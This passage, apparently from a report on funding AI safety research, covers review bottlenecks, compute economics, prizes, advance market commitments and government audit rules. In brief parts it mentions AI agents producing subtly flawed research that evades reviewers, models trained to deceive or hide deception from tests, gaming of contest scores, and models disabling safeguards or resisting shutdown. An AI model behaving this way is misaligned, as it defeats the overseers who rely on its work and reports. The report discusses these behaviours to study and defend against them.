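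Much alignment research can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that agents could produce convincing work containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe system. If undetected errors are common, extra spending can produce more apparent results while adding little safety, or even reducing it. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, co-wrote the paper.

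Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked for days. An agent can't test hundreds of fixes in a weekend if each test takes days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### When tokens get cheaper but experts don't

For example, a result that needs $1,000 of tokens and two hours of expert review at $150 an hour costs $1,300. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the cost falls to $400, so a dollar buys only 3.25 times as many results. Another tenfold fall in token prices lets a dollar buy only 29% more.

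The number of experts is also limited. The last column of the table assumes ten reviewers who can each spend 1,000 hours a year on this work, enough to review 5,000 results.

| Token price | Tokens per result | Review per result | Total per result | Most the field can usefully spend in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $1,000 | $300 | $1,300 | $6.5 million |
| One-tenth | $100 | $300 | $400 | $2.0 million |
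| One-hundredth | $10 | $300 | $310 | $1.55 million |

Cheaper tokens reduce how much money this field can usefully spend. At today's token price, $6.5 million is enough to keep all ten reviewers busy. If that price fell tenfold, $2 million would be enough, and the other $4.5 million would buy results that the reviewers had no time to check.

At that point, faster review saves more than cheaper tokens. Cutting the review from two hours to one saves $150 per result, while another tenfold fall in token prices saves $90. Faster review also lets the same ten people check 10,000 results a year instead of 5,000. Funders have little influence over token prices, but they can pay for clearer reports, better benchmarks and software that reruns experiments automatically.

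AI reviewers might save time too. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were poor, so we can't tell from this test whether that reviewer would recognise a good one, which it must do to save any useful work.

Two hours is also an optimistic estimate of grading time for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because proper grading took experts days. If grading takes 16 hours, a paper with $1,200 of model usage costs $3,600 in total, of which $2,400 is grading. Making tokens ten times cheaper would reduce the total by only 30%, to $2,520.

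### Whether compute can replace researchers

Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a group that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. Unlike σ, the price elasticity e used earlier concerns only one input and its own price.

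A common formula for research output F is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute, L is research labor, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough compute can make up for a shortage of researchers. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the work. The table shows how output grows when compute increases but the number of researchers doesn't, starting from equal amounts with γ = 0.5.

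| σ | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 (the limiting case) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 (the limiting case) | no change | no change |

Published estimates cover almost this whole range. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to compare changes in compute prices and wages with changes in research compute per employee. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and research compute per employee rose enough to give an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

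But the companies' models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the newest model took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and vice versa.

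The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates. An informal recalculation that counts better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute lowers the 2.58 estimate to 0.89, which would make compute and labor weak complements instead of substitutes.

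Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Other models assume a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it at 1, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats tasks within AI research as complements and warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress.

The estimates also describe companies building more capable models before AI agents did much of the work. A funder today can buy chips for experiments and tokens for agents, and can hire people if it can find them. No published estimate shows how well agents replace human judgment in safety research. The experiments above suggest that this depends on the task, since agents replaced a lot of human effort when a benchmark could score the work and much less when it couldn't.

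The best way for a funder to split its budget between compute and people depends heavily on σ. The ratio of compute spending to spending on people should change in proportion to (w/r)^(σ−1), where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If a group now spends half its budget on each and compute becomes ten times cheaper, it should raise the share for people to about 76% if σ is 0.5, but cut it to about 3% if σ is 2.58.

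A funder that can provide only compute should therefore look for groups whose researchers are waiting for chips or tokens, and stop adding compute once those researchers have no time to use more. A funder that can pay only for people should look for groups with unused compute. Either funder can do a lot of good even if σ is low, as long as it supplies the input the group lacks.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this by giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Funders could ask the same question in every grant application. Applicants would be guessing, and they would have a financial interest in the answer, but a group that expects little from doubling its compute probably shouldn't get more compute credits.

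### The shortage of reviewers and grantmakers

Funders face a similar bottleneck. Coefficient Giving calls staff time "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact" and sees more promising projects than people to work on them. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money its grantmakers can place well or the amount its researchers can supervise, whichever is smaller.

Coefficient has tried to get more from each grantmaker. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he founded. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, so the grant may increase the number of people who can check agents' theoretical work.

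Hiring more grantmakers is harder, because Coefficient wants experienced people who can set strategy and build programmes. Some of these people would otherwise supervise research. In the worked example with cheap tokens, a reviewer who leaves to become a grantmaker reduces the field's annual capacity by 500 results, or $200,000 of spending. The move is worthwhile if she finds neglected groups with time to use the money, but not if the groups she funds are already short of reviewers.

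## Prizes and advance purchase commitments

A funder with too few grantmakers can pay for results instead of choosing projects in advance. It describes what it wants, and researchers decide whether to try. Somebody still has to judge the submissions, and judging could become much more expensive now that an AI agent can write a research paper for about $1,000. Safety contests have paid for some useful tests and ideas, but none of the contests described here produced a solution to its main problem.

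### Four ways to pay for a result

A best-entry prize goes to whoever ranks highest, even if all the entries are poor. A fixed-standard prize goes only to someone who reaches a stated goal, so the sponsor may never have to pay. ARC Prize, a capabilities contest, offered both in 2025. It paid $25,000 to the team with the highest score on its puzzles (24%), but nobody claimed the fixed-standard grand prize.

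Unlike a prize, an advance market commitment pays for each unit sold, such as a dose of vaccine. Retroactive funding rewards finished work that has proved valuable, and the funder doesn't have to specify the work beforehand.

| Form | What the funder must specify | What the judge must verify | Why researchers may doubt the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | A topic and criteria for ranking | Which entry is best | Little reason, since somebody has to win |
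| Fixed standard | An exact goal | Whether an entry meets it | The sponsor may read the goal strictly |
| Advance market commitment | A product standard, a price and a total budget | Whether each product meets the standard, and how much of it buyers take | Payment may be many years away |
| After the fact | Almost nothing | How much the finished work was worth | The sponsor may never pay at all |

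A funder depends more on its judges when it specifies less. If it wants a method that stops AI systems from deceiving people, a fixed-standard prize would need a test that a deceptive system couldn't pass, and building that test may require solving most of the problem. A best-entry prize needs only experts who can rank the attempts, but it may pay for a method that doesn't work.

Researchers also have to believe that the sponsor will pay. Once they publish a finding, anyone can use it for free, so the sponsor gains little by paying. A binding contract solves this, as does having a third party hold the money. Many small prizes rely on the sponsor's reputation instead. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center warned entrants that it would make awards at its own discretion and that its rules weren't fully precise.

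### Why a buyer would bind itself in advance

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder explain in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that companies underinvest in such vaccines partly because of a hold-up problem. A company has to pay for research and factories before it negotiates a price. By then it can't recover the money, so buyers can push the price down.

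For example, suppose a vaccine would be worth $100 million more to its users than it costs to produce, and developing it would cost $60 million. The net gain would be $40 million. But if the company expects to get only half of the $100 million in later bargaining, it expects to lose $10 million and won't start the work. If donors commit beforehand to terms that give the company $65 million, it earns $5 million and everyone else gains $35 million.

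In the original design, donors reward research by topping up the price of each vaccine dose. In return, the company agrees to keep the price to poor countries close to the cost of production, so that the vaccine is affordable.

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds, using a formal model, that the best terms for a commitment depend on how close the product is to market. The commitment mainly has to encourage research when the product is distant, and to encourage companies to build enough factories when it has nearly finished its trials. A simple subsidy per dose is bad at getting factories built if there is only one supplier, because the supplier can slowly collect the whole fund with a small factory, and a larger one would only bring in the same money sooner. The solution is to give each company a share of the fund in proportion to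 the capacity it promises.

For distant products, a company could also meet the technical standard with something nobody wants. Kremer and colleagues recommend that the countries receiving the vaccine pay part of the price, so that donors spend money only on products with willing users. They also see these commitments as a supplement to research grants. The advantage of the commitments is that donors don't have to choose which projects to fund when companies know more than they do about which will work.

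### Vaccines and carbon removal

The best-known trial of an advance purchase commitment began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. GAVI, an international vaccine alliance, supervised the programme and offered companies ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. It projected a need for 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15% of that need, which entitled each company to 15% of the fund ($225 million).

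By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and by 2018 it reached almost half of the target children. Companies have developed three qualifying vaccines. Kremer and colleagues estimate that vaccinating more than 150 million children saved 700,000 lives, at an initial cost of about $83 for each year of healthy life.

These figures show that the vaccine was an excellent purchase, but not how much of the benefit came from the commitment. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when companies would have developed the vaccines without it, or what they would have charged. They make a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in GAVI countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcus than for rotavirus. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants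 would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

This is one comparison between two different diseases, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder all helped design the programme. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, describes the estimates as "spreadsheet empirics" and recommends further checks. The case is even weaker evidence about research, because the vaccines were already in late-stage trials and the commitment mainly encouraged production. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, also received substantial grants.

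Activists objected that $3.50 was well above the cost of production. The price later fell to $2.90 and both companies kept supplying, so Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably have joined for less. They defend a generous price because companies may not supply a vaccine if the offer is too low. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price created even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse, although the result depends on how donors would have used the savings.

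Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, has copied the advance purchase model to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. It began in 2022 with $925 million from companies including Stripe, Alphabet and Meta, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In June 2026, buyers including Anthropic committed a further $915 million. Most of the money goes to contracts that pay an agreed price per ton on delivery. Frontier also pays some young companies in advance, usually $250,000 to $1.5 million each, because they couldn't otherwise afford to deliver.

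By October 2026, these contracts covered 1.84 million tons for $679 million, or about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total. Frontier's *Progress* page warns that some of the rest may be delivered late or never. Under the main contracts, buyers pay nothing for undelivered tons.

Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that the carbon removal industry has grown from about a dozen companies to hundreds. Some of that growth would have happened anyway. Frontier's *Annual update 2024* (2025) gives slightly better evidence that the funding made a difference. It reports that Frontier's buyers were the first customers of 26 of the 33 companies they had paid in advance. Being first makes it more likely that their money mattered, though another buyer might have followed soon after.

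The industry also has no obvious customer after the commitment ends. *Frontier Secures $915 Million from Google, Anthropic and Tech Buyers* (Bush, 2026) notes that the industry depends on a few buyers and on uncertain government policy. Frontier now signs a contract only if it sees a credible source of long-term demand, such as regulation.

### A commitment for AI safety

No funder appears to have put money into an advance market commitment for AI safety. Part of the difficulty is that research findings can't be bought by the unit, as vaccines and carbon removal can. Once one developer has a better training method, every other developer can copy it at almost no cost, so a promise to buy such a finding is in effect a fixed-standard prize.

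Advance purchase commitments suit safety products that customers use repeatedly. Suppose donors promise $50 million to subsidise software that monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour. They pay $5 for every 1,000 agent-hours monitored, provided the software passes a hidden test and the customer pays at least $1 itself. The fund would cover 10 billion agent-hours. Kremer and colleagues recommend requiring a customer payment as a market test, but the test is weaker here than for vaccines, because a poor country wants a vaccine that works, while an AI company may prefer a monitor that rarely interrupts its agents.

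Companies would also try to influence the standard. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with a nearly finished product have the strongest reason to lobby for rules that fit it and exclude rivals. Politicians prefer such products too, because they can take credit while still in office. A safety commitment could therefore end up subsidising monitors that already exist. Smaller payments for milestones can help keep the commitment directed at a distant goal.

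### What safety prizes have produced

Prizes need less preparation than advance purchase commitments, and AI safety has had several. Most had total awards below the cost of one or two researchers for a year, which Resolution assumes to be $500,000 per researcher.

| Contest | Purse | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | $274,000 paid | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
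| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 offered | 99 | 11 third prizes, about $55,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 paid | nearly 100 | 8 prizes |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | over $100,000 planned | no entry needed | $75,000 by September |

The Alignment Research Center ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The system may know the diamond is gone, but training based on human judgments could teach it to answer as a fooled human would. Entrants won $5,000 to $20,000 for proposing training methods that survived all the counterexamples published by then.

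The Alignment Research Center's ELK contest didn't solve the problem, because the Center found further counterexamples to the main families of proposals. *ELK prize results* describes several perspectives and tricks as new, but most entries explored approaches the Center had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. The Center also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

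The contest got many hours of work for little money. Holden Karnofsky, who couldn't win because he was on the Center's board, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000. If the 197 proposals took 25 hours each, the prize money came to about $56 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid safety researchers for ideas. But Karnofsky wasn't excited by his own solutions and valued the exercise mostly for helping him understand the problem, so the contest may have been more useful as training than as research.

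The Inverse Scaling Prize looked for important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in other prizes. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* reports that the organisers gave only third prizes, because they found none of the robust, major long-term problems that would have justified the top award. The contest still produced 11 tasks whose results held up on several model series the organisers had kept back for checking, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $49,500 towards the prize, about a fifth of the advertised prize money. A sponsor can offer a large reward for a major discovery and pay much less if nobody makes one.

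SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety and funded by Schmidt Sciences, awarded $250,000 for new benchmarks. The full prize fund went to three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, according to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Benchmarks are a promising subject for a prize because good ones let AI agents try many ideas with little effort. However, the contest took 13 months from opening to results, and a benchmark that is useful at the start of such a period may be too easy by the end.

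Organisers' time has limited safety prizes from the beginning. The AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2019 received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds. LessWrong, a discussion site, lists the time the organisers needed and the prize's lack of prestige as bottlenecks.

Newer contests have competitors test each other's work. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* describes a 2025 contest in which Amazon chose ten university teams and funded them in advance. Some of the teams built automated attackers. Combining push and pull funding lets groups compete even if they can't finance the work themselves. In a 2026 Schmidt Sciences competition, one group of researchers creates deceptive behaviour in language models and another tries to detect it. The detecting teams don't know in advance what the deception will be, so they can't build a tool that only catches familiar examples.

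The AI Cyber Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2025, is a closer precedent for prizes won by AI labor. Teams built systems that found and repaired software flaws without human help. Organisers could plant flaws and check by computer whether a repair worked, so they didn't need an expert to read every attempt.

### Paying for work that proved valuable

Retroactive funding suits research whose value becomes clear only later. The Corrigibility Research Fund, launched in 2026, uses it for work on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to help people oversee and correct it. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised more than $100,000 in prizes and a similar amount in grants. For the prizes, the fund's manager, Max Harms, looks for good published work and takes suggestions rather than applications.

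Harms awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September for existing work on corrigibility, and planned to award more than $60,000 in December. The first two rounds went to about two dozen researchers, including $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for a method of building goals that accept correction. The average was roughly $3,000 per researcher, too little to support anyone for long. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, describes the awards as "more ad-hoc than I'd like" and as one person's view.

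Some of the winning work predates the fund, so the prizes can't have prompted it. They can only encourage later work, by leading researchers to expect more prizes. Harms wants the prizes to become regular and large enough for people to aim at them, but the fund's future isn't guaranteed. For now, a researcher deciding whether to spend six months on corrigibility can't put much weight on a possible prize.

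An earlier prize also came with much larger grants. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for publishing the results of a tournament on existential risk. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but soon after the tournament it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research.

Investors could in principle finance research in return for a share of any later prize. Manifund illustrates this with its early support for Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. If Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution's $160 million grant, its share is $32 million, or 53 times what it raised. At that rate, Manifund's $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all such grants.

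Nobody has offered Manifund this money, and the calculation is very sensitive to the 20% share. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the return no longer covers the $5.2 million. Counting only the $108 million that Coefficient committed unconditionally also makes the return fall slightly short. The bigger problem is that a large grant reflects what a funder expects from an organisation, and Resolution hasn't yet had time to prove that its research works. Paying early donors on this basis would reward them for predicting Coefficient's choices.

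Small funders sometimes hold back because they expect a larger one to pay, so a project waits for months. In some cases, the larger funder could help by repaying them whenever it backs the same project. This would give small funders a reason to move first, and good projects would start sooner, but the larger funder would have less money for new work.

### When the entrants are AI agents

AI agents make it much cheaper to enter a contest. Suppose n entrants have equal chances of winning a prize of V dollars, and each entry costs c dollars to produce. Each entrant expects to win V/n, so new entrants join until V/n falls to c, which gives n = V/c.

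If teams enter a contest for a $1 million prize until their total spending equals the prize, 20 teams enter when each entry costs $50,000. If agents cut that cost to $1,000, about what Kirgis and colleagues' agents spent on each paper, 1,000 teams enter. At $2,000 to judge each entry, the total cost of judging rises from $40,000 to $2 million, twice the prize. In general, judging costs more than the prize whenever an entry costs less to produce than to judge.

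Real contests won't follow this formula exactly. If one laboratory has a much better private model, other teams may not compete. But large prizes already attract many teams. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford’s Biomni-AD team wins $1 million prize for Alzheimer’s research tool* (2026) reports more than 180 submissions to a contest for AI systems that help with Alzheimer's research. The judges considered scientific rigour, originality and likely value, which no automatic score can measure well. Judging 180 entries in full at $2,000 each would cost $360,000.

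Extra entries can be worth the expense if they bring different ideas. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of solving the problem, 20 entries have an 18% chance of producing at least one solution, and 1,000 are almost certain to. But many agents run on the same few models, and even human entrants to the ELK contest converged on similar proposals. If the 1,000 entries contain only 50 distinct ideas, the chance of a solution falls to about 39%, and the judges still have to sort through 1,000 entries.

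The sponsor could charge an entry fee or use an AI system to reject the weakest entries. The table assumes a $2,000 fee, and automated screening that costs $20 an entry and passes 5% of entries to the judges.

| Contest | Entries | Spent on research | Cost of screening and judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, $50,000 an entry | 20 | $1 million | $40,000 |
| AI agents, $1,000 an entry | 1,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
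| AI agents, with automated screening | 1,000 | $1 million | $120,000 |
| AI agents, with a $2,000 fee | 333 | $333,000 | $667,000, paid from fees |

Screening looks much cheaper, but only if it rarely rejects the best entry. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms describes trying something similar with grant applications. He read more than 100 himself, then had Claude assess 93 of them independently. They disagreed about whether the applicant was promising in 21% of cases, and Harms points out that labelling every application "Not Promising" would have matched his judgments more often than Claude did. After a second look, he usually agreed with Claude, so Claude was a useful second reader, but a sponsor that relied on either of them alone would have made some different choices.

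Using Claude also didn't save Harms much time. The check took about 13 hours, although he did other work during much of it, and he had already read every application. In two cases, Claude favoured applicants who, in Harms's view, had cited his work only superficially to win his approval. Entrants to a prize could go further by testing hundreds of drafts on a similar AI system and submitting the one it rated highest.

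A fee makes entrants pay to have their work judged, but in the example it cuts spending on research by two-thirds. It also discourages small groups with good ideas. A deposit works better if the sponsor returns it to everyone whose entry meets a basic standard, because serious researchers then lose little by entering. The sponsor could also accept only one entry from each verified team. A team with 50 drafts would then have to choose its best, which moves much of the judging from the sponsor to the entrants.

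None of these measures stops an entry from meeting the standard without solving the problem. Even honest entrants can do this by luck, and the chance that one of them will rises with the number of entries. With the same 3-point noise as in the earlier example of 150 methods, the best of 20 equally good methods would appear about 5.6 points above average, and the best of 1,000 nearly 10. A prize for an 8-point improvement could then go to a method that improves nothing.

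Retesting the winner on fresh data removes most of this luck but not deliberate tricks, such as the score-watching in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Sponsors can limit such tricks by hiding the tests, restricting how often entrants see a score, and delaying part of the payment until other groups have reproduced the result on different models. The delay is hardest on small groups. Reproduction helps only if the standard measures the right thing. A method that teaches models to hide deception from every available test will also pass when other groups run those tests.

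## Government purchasing and audit rules as demand for safety tools

Unlike a prize sponsor, which can only offer money, a government can also require AI companies to pay for evidence that their systems are safe. The testing, auditing and monitoring that produce this evidence are called assurance, and demand for it is still weak. US agencies must ask AI suppliers for documents that the leading developers mostly publish already, and the first state law to make developers buy audits won't require one until 2028.

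### From a rule to a research budget

A government can buy safety tools or research for its own use, set safety conditions on the AI systems it buys, or require developers to buy audits. The first two are procurement, while the third is regulation because it applies even to developers that sell nothing to the government.

Suppose a law makes large developers show every year that their monitoring software catches AI agents that try to disable safeguards. Each developer then sets aside money for tests, and testing firms compete for it. A testing firm with many customers has a reason to automate its work by paying for AI agents to write test cases and analyse the results. The law adds safety research only if a testing firm automates in this way, or if developers improve their monitors to pass.

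If the law accepts a written policy as evidence, developers will hire lawyers instead of testers. The market may also be too small to justify much investment. Suppose ten developers each pay $2 million a year for an audit, and $900,000 of that covers 6,000 hours of expert work. Software that costs $3 million to build would halve those hours and save $450,000 per audit. A firm that did all ten audits would recover its investment in eight months. Five firms with two audits each would need more than three years, and by then the models might have changed too much for the software to work. A foundation could avoid this problem by paying for software that all five firms can use.

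Audit fees are also small compared with developers' own safety budgets. If the auditors in this example spent 15% of their $20 million on better tools, that would come to $3 million a year. If a demanding standard led Anthropic alone to raise its safety compute spending by 5%, from a rough estimate of $1.1 billion, that would add $55 million. The requirements auditors have to check therefore matter much more for safety spending than the fees they charge.

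### What US agencies must ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued two memos in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They replaced memos from the previous administration (Department of Energy, 2026). The White House (2025) presented them as a way to speed up adoption, and one official blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow progress.

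M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets public benefits. Agencies must train staff to oversee these systems, let affected people appeal, and stop using any system that falls short, according to the National Law Review. They can waive a practice but must publish and justify the waiver. Because these duties fall on the agency, they create more demand for staff training than for tests of the model. M-25-22, Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way.

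OMB's director, Russell Vought, set more specific conditions in December 2025 with M-26-04, or *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Language models that agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully and stay politically neutral. For each new purchase, the agency has to request four things:

- the developer's acceptable-use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
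- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs, for which a general inbox is enough.

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of political bias tests or benchmark scores for honesty, but its requests should focus on truthfulness and neutrality. The memo contains no request for evidence on whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it, switch off monitoring or resist a shutdown. Many system cards cover tests for these behaviors because the developers chose to run them. The rule has no effect on a developer that would have published the same card anyway.

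The enforcement terms are stronger than the evidence requirements. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to fix a violation. They can also use the documents to compare bids if the invitation to bid includes relevant criteria. An agency could therefore reward good alignment testing now, without a new law.

M-26-04 doesn't apply to national security systems, where a misaligned model could do some of the worst damage, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there when practicable. It also expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so a company considering a three-year investment in testing software can't count on the rule lasting that long.

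A separate order in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had 90 days. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) was still asking the administration to publish the voluntary framework for these reviews. Keeping the framework secret may protect sensitive tests, but it also prevents outside firms from building tools to meet the standard.

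States also set purchasing rules. In March 2026, California's governor ordered his administration to ensure that AI procurement protects civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Protecting these rights is a good reason to test a system, but it leads to different tests from the ones alignment researchers need.

### What a government's business is worth

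In 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's sales reached roughly $10 billion a quarter in late 2026. Even if it received the full $200 million in one year, that would be about 0.5% of its annual sales at that rate. Civilian agencies paid far less, with OpenAI and Anthropic offering them a year's access for $1 in 2025.

Those $1 offers suggest that revenue understates the government's influence. The companies wanted federal users enough to charge almost nothing, perhaps because a federal contract reassures banks and hospitals or because agencies may pay full price later.

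Still, a small customer can demand only so much. Suppose a developer earns $80 million in profit from a $200 million federal contract. It would spend $5 million on extra tests to keep the contract, but it wouldn't delay a new model by a month if the delay cost it $1 billion in commercial sales and, at the same 40% margin, $400 million in profit. Purchasing conditions can therefore get a developer to produce test evidence more easily than they can get it to hold back a model. Governments could ask for more if they shared one standard, since a single set of tests would give a developer access to many buyers.

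Britain has put more effort into the supply of assurance. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for independent AI assurance and announced an £11 million innovation fund for new tools. It had earlier counted 524 firms in the British assurance market, which added about £1 billion a year to the economy. The fund equals about 1% of that amount, and the market includes checks on privacy and fairness as well as alignment. The fund is push funding, which helps firms develop tools but doesn't give them customers.

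The AI Security Institute provides some direct demand. Its £27 million Alignment Project funds research through grants rather than purchases, and the institute writes many of its own tests. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which makes audits cheaper but shrinks the market for firms that hoped to sell similar software.

### Who has to buy an audit

Illinois has gone furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must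 publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit checks whether the company complies with the law, not whether its models are aligned. Each developer must write a safety framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The auditor checks that the company has a framework, follows it and has adequate internal controls. But the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it.

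The fines under Illinois's AI safety law are too small to worry a large developer. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives them as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A published report listing a company's failures might worry its customers and investors more.

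California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone who hasn't registered with the state from selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply for the higher status of "independent verification organization". Its final text explicitly allows developers to operate without an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

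SB 813 may still create some demand through the courts. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of losing $500 million in such a suit, an expected loss of $10 million a year. An audit that reduced that expected loss by a fifth would be worth $2 million a year. A developer that expects courts to give audits little weight would pay much less.

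The governor has since brought some deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 2027. The law had set a January 2029 deadline for opening the register, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives both May and December 2027 as the new deadline.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because it expected a separate Californian regime to fragment auditing standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. SB 813 partly addresses the group's objection by directing the state to accept existing audits that meet its requirements. That would reduce duplicate paperwork, but a company that reuses an old audit has less need to pay for new tests.

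Executives from the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. They promised to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it.

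On paper, the accord gives external auditors a better question to answer than the Illinois law does. They are supposed to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Answering that properly would mean attacking the controls to see whether they hold, which is close to safety research. But the companies choose both the auditor and the tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules.

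| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Documents relevant to truthfulness and neutrality | In force, lapses December 2027 unless extended |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Annual independent audit of compliance | Audits from January 2028 |
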